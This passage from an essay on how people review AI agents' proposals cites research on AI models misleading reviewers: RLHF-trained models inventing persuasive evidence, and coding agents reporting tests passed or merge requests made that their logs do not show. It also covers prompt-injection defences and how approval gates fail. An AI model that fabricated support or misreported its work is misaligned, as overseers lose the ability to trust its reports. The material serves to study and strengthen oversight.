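If the logic is good, the reviewer has to rely on her knowledge of the facts and her willingness to check them. Danry and colleagues looked for personal traits that might protect people and found little. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably more resistant to wrong verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. This doesn't show that expertise is useless, because self-ratings are a poor measure of actual knowledge.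 A finance manager who knows that the supplier has not changed banks will not be swayed by a well-written rationale, but one who only feels that she knows the supplier may be no safer than a stranger.

### Models trained to win approval

Before chatbots were common, researchers had already found that explanations affect whether people accept an AI's recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with AI systems about as accurate as they were, on three sets of tasks. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with language models. In its experiments with 80 people, those who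 checked factual claims using a model's explanations relied on the model too much when the explanation was wrong.

More worryingly, training may make wrong answers more persuasive. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for producing responses that people rate highly. Usually a second model, the reward model, predicts those ratings. If raters can't always tell correct answers from wrong ones, training can reward wrong answers that sound right.

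Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models were barely more accurate after RLHF, but human evaluators approved many more of their wrong outputs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a short program, and could consult the passage or run the program.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
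|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being careless. The model's wrong answers had become more persuasive. Before training, the model often undermined its own argument, for instance by defending one option and then choosing the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

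The claim about training now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that training on the question task cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. When they fixed this in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They accept that the danger is real in principle, but think the original experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

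The replication did not repeat the test with human evaluators, which is the more relevant part of the original result here. In the original, the model was rewarded for sounding right and learned to argue about stories it had mostly not seen. People who had the whole passage then approved its wrong answers more often than before the training. This is poor evidence about normal training, but quite good evidence that a confident argument can persuade reviewers even when the model lacks the facts, at least when they have only three minutes to judge it.

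*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language on a test about marketplace advice. These included unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. A reviewer who checked each sentence of a rationale that used paltering might find nothing false.

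### When an explanation helps

Explanations can still be useful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI system is asked whether there is a way through a maze, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also highlights its path, she can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much quicker than finding one, so the explanation lets her catch the system's mistakes with little effort, even if the system is better at mazes than she is.

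Showing a path helps a reviewer most when the path is clear, because it then proves that the maze has a solution. A path that crosses a wall shows only that this path is wrong, since another might exist. If the system answers that the maze has no solution, it has no path to show.

Most explanations in the research instead list the factors that weighed most in a prediction, such as a defendant's age and record in a forecast of reoffending. Such a list may describe how the system works, but it doesn't let anyone check whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let the reader verify the answer. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five results where it did. They also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three they did equally well without the explanations.

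The match may partly reflect how Fok and Weld sorted the studies. They did so after the results were published, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. For example, they count written reasons for trivia answers as verifiable, but not the written reasons for answers to logic problems in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Their general point is still consistent with other evidence. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 results from experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

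The later experiments mostly fit as well. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues generally lacked the expertise to check an explanation of a difficult exam question, and longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanation about Brazil could be checked because it gave both population figures, and people agreed with it and the other self-contradicting explanations less often. But most still agreed, so people don't necessarily check an explanation when they can. Similarly, some programmers in the previous section had proof of a defect on their screens and didn't recognise it. Time matters too. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could in principle have looked up every quotation, but they had only three minutes to search a passage of several thousand words.

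Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what an explanation can add. Suppose a system computes its explanation from its inputs and its prediction, and an ideal reasoner already has both. The explanation can't improve her decisions, because it contains nothing she could not have worked out. Its value to real people lies in helping them use information they would otherwise miss. For the payment, let s stand for whether the email is genuine or forged, x for everything the agent read, and z for the rationale it wrote from x. Then

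P(s | x, z) = P(s | x)

If one email in 50 with exactly these features is a forgery, the chance of forgery is still 2% after she reads the rationale, however long or clear it is.

The finance manager is not an ideal reasoner and has not read all of x, so the rationale can be very useful to her. She can learn from it that the change of account came by email two days before the due date. If the model is good, the rationale may also include the general knowledge that fraudsters often do this. She might then decide that 2% is too high a risk for £180,000. But she can't use the rationale to distinguish this email from a genuine one with the same features.

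That limit doesn't show in the maze example because the drawing is the maze. Fok and Weld make a similar assumption in their second example of a verifiable explanation, a passage that answers a factual question, when they specify that it comes from a trusted source. But if the maze were made of real hedges and someone had tampered with the map, a careful person could trace the highlighted path, see that it crosses no walls on paper, and wrongly confirm that it is correct. She would have to check the hedges themselves to find the mistake.

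## Listing the premises and choosing which to check

A reviewer who accepts that some facts need checking outside the proposal still has to decide which ones. The payment to the supplier rests on eight premises, and verifying them all could mean contacting the supplier, the warehouse and the budget holder about every invoice. Suppose the finance manager has time for two checks. She can choose them by taking the argument apart on paper before she decides whether she agrees with it:

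1. Write down the conclusion as a specific action, such as paying £180,000 into this account by Friday.
2. List each fact the conclusion needs, one to a line, as a statement that could be true or false.
3. Mark the facts that would reverse the decision if they were false.
4. Note what the agent assumed, and what it searched for and did not find.
5. Choose which facts to verify, starting with the marked ones that came from outside the company.

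Here is how the eight premises might look after the third step, with a column for who supplied each one.

| Premise | What she should do if it is false | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier is on the approved list | Refuse | The company |
| 2. The budget holder signed the order | Refuse | The company |
| 3. The supplier delivered everything | Refuse until the goods arrive | The supplier, in its delivery note |
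| 4. The invoice matches the order | Refuse and ask for a corrected invoice | The agent, by comparing the two |
| 5. The company has not yet paid | Refuse | The company |
| 6. Payment falls due on Friday | Pay on a different day | The supplier, in its invoice |
| 7. Company policy is to pay in these circumstances | Refuse or ask for an exception | The company |
| 8. The supplier has a new account | Refuse | Whoever wrote the email |

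The due date came from outside, but it isn't worth a phone call, because an error would only make the company pay a genuine bill early or late. She can confirm premise 4 in a minute by opening two documents. She then calls the warehouse about the delivery, and the supplier about the new account, using the supplier's number from the original contract.

The fourth step also points to the account. The agent assumed that the email came from the supplier. If it had also searched for a second notice of the change, such as a letter, and found none, it would probably have left both the assumption and the failed search out of its rationale.

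### Why people miss errors they could correct

A reviewer can know a fact that contradicts a premise and still approve the proposal. For example, the finance manager may have heard last week that the supplier was not changing anything, but fail to connect this with the sentence about a new account.

Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people trick questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though in the Bible Noah built it. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that the participants knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. They still answered 52.3% of the trick questions as if nothing were wrong, an error psychologists call the Moses illusion.

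The illusion depends on the false name being close to the true one. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name instead, nobody was fooled. One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember only until enough of it fits. Moses is a biblical figure, and the animals and the ark are right, so people accept the sentence. A forged notice of new bank details may also fit nearly everything the finance manager remembers about the supplier.

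Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 20 trick questions, always with "can't say" as a possible answer, and the students still answered almost half as if the false premise were true. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, but this incentive reduced the Moses illusion only slightly. Expertise in the subject also reduces it. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught more errors when errors were more common, which suggests that reviewers may miss more of them at a gate where nearly every premise is true.

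The wording of the sentence can make a larger difference. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements for people to judge true or false, people missed 26.5% of the errors. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) reviews several experiments that changed the position of the false word. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, people missed 9.2% of errors when the sentence put the false name in focus, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind", and 34.1% when it put something else in focus.

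Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short passages, such as a sentence about bloodletting that had rats in place of leeches. People caught 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses, where writers usually put details they expect readers to take for granted.

The agent's eighth premise has this structure. It reads "The supplier's current account is a new one, with details in an email from its accounts department." The claim that the accounts department sent the email appears only in the last phrase, as if it were already established. The reviewer should write "The supplier's accounts department sent this email" on a separate line, which makes her more likely to ask how anyone knows. One phone call can settle both claims, so she can still count them as one premise when she plans her checks.

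Drawing attention to a word can also cause false alarms, however. Büttner describes an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers in which people first studied the true facts, sometimes with the key name in capitals. The capitals helped people catch false names later, but also led them to object to more sound questions. A premise list could likewise lead a reviewer to catch more false premises and object to more true ones. These experiments also used trivia, so they support the second step of the procedure only indirectly.

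### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from each one. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true.

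In one problem, people were told, in effect, that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and they had to judge whether it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It doesn't follow, because the premises show that some cigarettes are not addictive but allow that everything addictive is a cigarette. Most people accept the conclusion anyway because they know it is true.

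| Argument | Accepted, believable conclusion | Accepted, unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. Two further experiments with 96 students showed the same pattern, but weaker. About two thirds accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even when the instructions stressed logic more.

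Some of these students thought aloud as they worked. Those who talked only about the conclusion accepted 73% of the invalid but believable arguments, and those who started from the conclusion and then looked at the premises accepted 78%. Those who started from the premises accepted 54%, which is still a poor result. The students chose their own approach, so the order may not have caused the difference.

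The payment argument is valid, so checking its logic more carefully would not save the £180,000. But belief bias can discourage a reviewer from examining the premises. If the agent proposed paying £180,000 to a dentist, the finance manager would look for the mistake. Paying an approved supplier on time is ordinary, so she would see nothing in the conclusion to make her suspicious. She should write the conclusion down first, to see which facts it depends on, and consider whether it seems reasonable last.

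### Testing a list of requirements and assumptions

The closest test of a premise list is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of people reviewing the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study shows why the fourth step of the procedure matters. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only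 two participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary with citations linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
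|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The list had the highest catch rate and no false alarms, so it did not simply make people more suspicious. But each display had its own three tasks, and the list's tasks may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on about 23 judgements per display, so the gap between the flowchart and the list is six judgements.

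The participants' comments give a plausible reason for the gap. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process. Several participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One preferred this display because it showed what the agent could not find.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new interface, with links to the agent's full record, and compared it with the original. This time they balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 72.9% with the original to 77.1% with the new one.

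The new interface doesn't seem to have helped participants catch more errors. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the other interface. Programmers who missed silent defects were similarly confident.

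This is a disappointing result for premise lists, though the study may have hidden some of their benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which would help them equally with either interface. A more serious problem is that the researchers, who wrote the list by hand, followed the agent's account of its work even when that account was wrong. If the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. The study therefore tested a tidier version of the agent's own claims, with green ticks that gave reviewers a good reason to stop checking.

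### Why the agent's summary is a poor source for the list

A list written by the agent may leave out premises, even though the agent has read all the documents, because its account of its own work omits a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a final report and a log of actions, the report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

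Most of this omission is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. But a reviewer can't tell from the report whether the missing actions matter. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a short report is a weak warning sign.

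Some agents also reported results that nothing in their logs could have established. One reported that all tests passed, when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They drew these 99 from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the unsupported share of all claims could be quite different. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the tests, for example, might well have passed if the agent had run them.

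When an agent departed from its plan, the sequence of actions in its report also tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done, though reports generally followed the log when the agent kept to its plan. The researchers do not know why. In the payment example, an agent might plan to compare the delivery note with the order, skip that step, and still report that everything arrived.

Assumptions are even harder to see. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, and are less clear about the decisions agents make and the data they use behind the scenes. An assumption is one of these decisions, and an agent is unlikely to list one that it doesn't treat as an assumption.

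A better source for the list is the rule that the proposal has to satisfy. The company's policy requires an approved supplier, a signed order, delivered goods, a matching invoice and the supplier's current account. The company can turn these requirements into a standard list before any invoice arrives, so that the reviewer can see whether the agent has left one out of its proposal. She can also ask how the agent established each fact, for example by comparing the order with the delivery note. If it only read an email, nobody has checked the fact.

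An unusual proposal may have no such rule, in which case the reviewer has to list the premises herself. She can still take some from the agent's summary, but she should add any that the conclusion depends on and that are missing from the summary.

### Telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for

A general request to review something carefully may be much less effective than a specific one. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a code change containing two planted security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe method of encryption. One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. A third was also given a general security checklist, and a fourth received a short checklist tailored to that code and its flaws.

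Developers who were told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the flaws. The checklists, even the tailored one, added no significant benefit. They were hard to ignore, because the instructions asked participants to work through every item and the software warned them about any they had left unanswered.

For the payment, this suggests replacing "please review this invoice" with "find out whether this account belongs to the supplier". Rewording the instruction takes little effort, but it may distract reviewers from other faults, such as a missing delivery.

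The checklist result is a reason for caution about the premise list. If a company turns the list into a form with eight boxes, reviewers may learn to fill it in without thinking about the facts. A tick beside "bank details confirmed" is worthless if nobody rang the supplier. The list is useful mainly for choosing which premises to check, and none of these experiments tested it for that purpose.

### What two checks can catch

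Some simple arithmetic shows why the choice matters. If exactly one premise is false, and the reviewer refuses the proposal whenever a check exposes it, then

catch rate = P(she checks the false premise) × P(the check exposes it)

If she picks two of the eight premises at random to check, she will pick the false one 25% of the time. A check can fail because the person who answers the phone may be mistaken or may confirm the details without looking. If a check exposes a false premise four times in five, she catches the false one 20% of the time.

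Now suppose she checks the decisive premises that outsiders supplied, and that these include the false one 75% of the time. Her catch rate rises to 60%. All the inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Premises checked | Chance of including the false one | Chance that the check exposes it | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random, perfect checks | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Two at random | 25% | 80% | 20% |
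| Two decisive ones from outsiders | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| All eight | 100% | 80% | 80% |

She would need six random checks to match the two chosen ones. For each forged invoice of £180,000, the expected loss falls from £144,000 with two random checks to £72,000 with two chosen ones. The 75% may be optimistic, but choosing is better than picking at random as long as her two choices include the false premise more than 25% of the time. At 40%, the catch rate would be 32%.

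How well she checks a premise matters just as much as which one she chooses. If she calls the number in the forged email, she has almost no chance of exposing the fraud, even if she chose the right premise to check.

Checking all eight premises instead of two catches more false ones, but it takes four times as long and raises more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a true premise 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, two checks would delay about 4% of sound payments and eight would delay about 15%.

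Choosing which premises to check by who supplied them works best against deliberate fraud. An agent can misread the company's own records as easily as an outsider's email, and those records can be out of date. The reviewer can check for misreadings by opening the documents herself, and save her two phone calls for facts she can't settle from any document in the file.

A fraudster who learns that she always checks bank details might forge a delivery note instead. Her 75% would then fall, because it depends on the false premise being where she expects it. If she sometimes uses one of her two checks on a random premise, she will catch slightly fewer of the usual frauds, but no premise will be completely safe to forge.

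## Showing where each premise came from

The finance manager decided which two phone calls to make by asking who had supplied each premise. She can't rely on the rationale for this, because it may omit or misreport a source. A provenance display shows where each premise came from, who could have written it and when. Here is what five kinds of display would show her about the supplier's new account.

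| Display | What she would see | What it can expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation link | A link to the email | An invented source, if she opens the link | Everything, if she doesn't |
| Source passage | The sentence with the new account number, beside the premise | A misreading or an invention | A false statement in the source |
| Origin label | "From an email. Sender outside the company" | A premise that rests on someone with no authority over it | A lie from someone who has that authority |
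| Timestamp or live record | The age of the supplier's file, or its current contents | A value that has gone out of date | A record that was wrong from the start |
| Raw data | The whole email, with its technical headers, and the file's history of changes | Oddities that a summary leaves out | A careful forgery |

### Links that few people open

Citation links are the easiest display to build. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links that the researchers had drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

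Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), although checking meant only holding the mouse over a link to see its address. When they checked a random citation, its trust advantage disappeared. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A link can therefore make a proposal more convincing even if the reviewer never looks at the source.

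That experiment measured trust rather than how often people caught errors. The quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Some answers came with three links to real, mostly accurate pages.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
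| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 |

Links helped people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so the links did more than make people more suspicious in general. But even in the best condition, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When a wrong answer came with links, those who opened one rejected it 37.0% of the time, and those who didn't rejected it 24.2% of the time. Some of that gap probably exists because careful people click more. Even those who clicked still gave the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. People opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation to read, though the difference was only marginally significant. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation.

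A citation may also point to the wrong document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) observes that people tend to assume a cited document influenced the statement it supports, though usually nobody has verified this. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even the relevant links came from a web search run after the chatbot had written its answer. An agent could take an account number from an email but cite the supplier's contract. The finance manager would discover this if she opened the contract, but otherwise she would not know about the email.

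### Putting the evidence beside the claim

If people don't open links, the interface can put the relevant passage on the screen. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate.

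The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. When its verdict was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of those sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than people without help when the verdict was wrong.

Another group saw only the search results and selected quotations. They judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the AI's hidden verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. People without help scored 61.5%, slightly below the 64.0%, but that difference could easily be chance. This was the only version of the assistant that helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

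But the benefit didn't last when Jain and colleagues repeated the test after people from the same pool had had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence now lowered accuracy. A finance manager who has checked hundreds of invoices may similarly gain little from quotations that would help a beginner.

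Marking up an AI's argument can be worse than leaving it plain. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models answer arithmetic and reading questions and tag the phrases in their answers that used facts from the question. The tags appeared as coloured highlights, so a reader could match each highlighted phrase to a fact. The researchers then showed 63 students ten answers each, with or without the highlights, and allowed up to two minutes per answer.

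| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

The wording of the answers was the same in both versions, so the colours alone made students faster and more trusting. Their d′ also fell, from about 1.4 to 1.1. A highlight shows that the answer mentions a fact from the question, but the answer can still misuse that fact.

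Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights would help whenever more than about three quarters of the answers are correct. If 99% of the proposals at a review gate are sound, highlights would therefore raise the share of correct decisions but also let more fraudulent proposals through.

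In the DeepMind experiment, the most useful display left out the AI's conclusion, so people had to form their own view of the evidence. An approval gate has to tell the reviewer what she is approving, so it can't hide the conclusion entirely, but it can show her the sentence from the email before the agent's argument for paying.

The choice of passage matters too. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested source passages with eight people who were checking AI answers about documents. One participant complained that the passages from an ordinary retrieval system looked like search results and did not explain the answer. Participants often turned to keyword searches when a passage was missing or inadequate, and they found long passages hard to interpret. These comments are useful to a designer, but eight people are too few to establish a catch rate.

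### How origin labels follow data through an agent

A passage shows what the source contains, but the reviewer also needs to know who could have written it. The agent could tell her, but it might be wrong, or the source might have misled it. A more reliable method is for software outside the model to label each piece of data when it arrives and keep track of the label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind called FIDES, built at Microsoft. Applied to the invoice, it would work roughly like this:

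1. A tool fetches the email and attaches a label to it. The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, which for this email means anyone able to send the company a message. The purchase order gets a label of its own, and so can a single field, such as an account number.
2. When the agent combines data, the system combines the labels.
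3. The system stores the untrusted email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the email.
4. If the planning model needs a fact from the email, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. The system can force the second model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the email's label.
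5. Before any consequential action, the system compares the labels with a policy. The policy could require a trusted source for the account number, in which case this payment would fail.

For the second step, let W(x) be the set of people who could have written x. Anything the agent makes from x and y has the label

W(x, y) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

If Ann or Bob could have written one document, and Bob or Carol could have written another, then any of the three could have influenced a summary of both. With the simpler labels, anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

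The third step is needed because nobody can say exactly which inputs shaped a model's output. The cautious rule is to give the output the combined label of everything the model had read. Once the planning model has read one outside email, the system would then label everything that model writes as untrusted. The reviewer would see the same warning beside all eight premises, including those from the company's own records, so the warning wouldn't help them decide which to check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem, and notes that FIDES and CaMeL (a system by Debenedetti and colleagues) both address it by separating the planning model from the model that reads untrusted data.

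With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, but attacks still worked without the policy checks. FIDES blocks actions that break the policy, but a company could instead send them to a reviewer, with the label shown beside the account number. The email's text can't change the label, however persuasive it is.

The fixed formats in the fourth step are better at stopping planted instructions than false facts. Costa and colleagues note that a policy might safely accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data, because one bit leaves almost no room for an attack. But if the question is whether the head of department approved a refund, a false "yes" is enough for a liar to succeed.

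### Origin displays at an approval gate

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this sort of tracking in 80 volunteers. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the fault.

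Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated in one place what the file came from and where it was going, with links to the relevant events.

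| Interface | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| Linked history | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Linking the facts together seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per interface the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the linked history reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each group approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

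The statements about the file's history were always correct in this experiment. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would produce such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a real display would sometimes omit the crucial fact. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should give reviewers wrong or incomplete statements and measure whether they notice.

These catch rates are much higher than the 13.6% for dangerous commands in Claude Code, but the volunteers made only 12 decisions, and half of them involved an unsafe action. A complete history was also enough to reveal these faults, but it would not have exposed the forged email.

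### Showing the current record

A premise can come from the right source and still be out of date. A timestamp shows the reviewer how old the information is, but not whether the record has changed since. The interface can check by reading the record again at the moment of approval.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents in place of human reviewers. In one task, an agent booked a clinic appointment, and the software changed the location of a session after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 completed 0 of 16 bookings correctly when the confirmation step showed nothing extra, 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder to verify and a link to the record, and 15 of 16 when it also showed the current location.

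In a second task, agents approved insurance claims while the reimbursement limit changed. The correct payment was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

If a customer claims £1,000 with a £100 deductible, and the limit has just fallen from £950 to £700, the correct payout drops from £900 to £700. An agent that relies on the limit it read earlier overpays by £200, even though its arithmetic is correct.

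| Model | Correct, nothing extra shown | Correct, current policy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 rechecked the policy without prompting, perhaps because these instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions had no equivalent. Sonnet 5's improvement was significant in its planned test but not after correction for all the tests in the paper, and Gemini's was not significant. The agents ran each case once per condition with a limited number of actions, so displaying the value may also have helped by saving steps.

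The clinic result is still striking because the link led to the fact the agent needed. People also tend to leave links unopened, so a gate should probably display the supplier's current account number instead of a reminder to look it up. Kadu and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who might respond differently.

### When the reviewer has the raw data

Medical publishing offers some evidence on whether raw data helps reviewers detect false data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to that journal over about three years. He judged that false data appeared in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a record for each patient, compared with 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had only the manuscript. He used "zombie" for trials with data so false that he considered them fatally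 flawed.

A table of averages can look normal even if someone has copied blocks of patient data from one part of a spreadsheet to another, and the copying is visible only in the spreadsheet.

However, the gap between 44% and 2% overstates the benefit of raw data if the journal was more likely to request it for papers that already looked suspicious. Suppose Carlisle could detect every false trial from patient records but only one in five from the manuscript alone. If the journal requested records at random, he would find false data about five times as often in the trials with records. But if it targeted suspicious papers, so that 44% of the trials with records were false and only 5% of the rest, he would find false data in 44% of the first group and 1% of the second. That is a 44-fold difference, even though having the records would still make him only five times as likely to detect a given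 false trial.

Carlisle also decided for himself which trials were false, and he knew which ones had patient records. A fairer test would have someone judge each trial from its manuscript alone, then again with the patient records.

Later work at the journal supports the general conclusion. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that identifying problematic trials often depended on individual patient data. All the problematic trials came from single centres, and they tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise he could not reliably distinguish them from the rest. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, describes nine months in which the journal requested patient data for every randomised trial it sent to peer review. Because the journal asked everyone, the editor's suspicions did not affect whose data it requested, although authors with something to hide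 may still have been less likely to reply.

Raw data also takes time and skill to use. A finance manager who opens the full email might notice that the sender's address differs from the supplier's by one letter, but only if she looks closely and knows the right address.

### An authentic source can still be wrong

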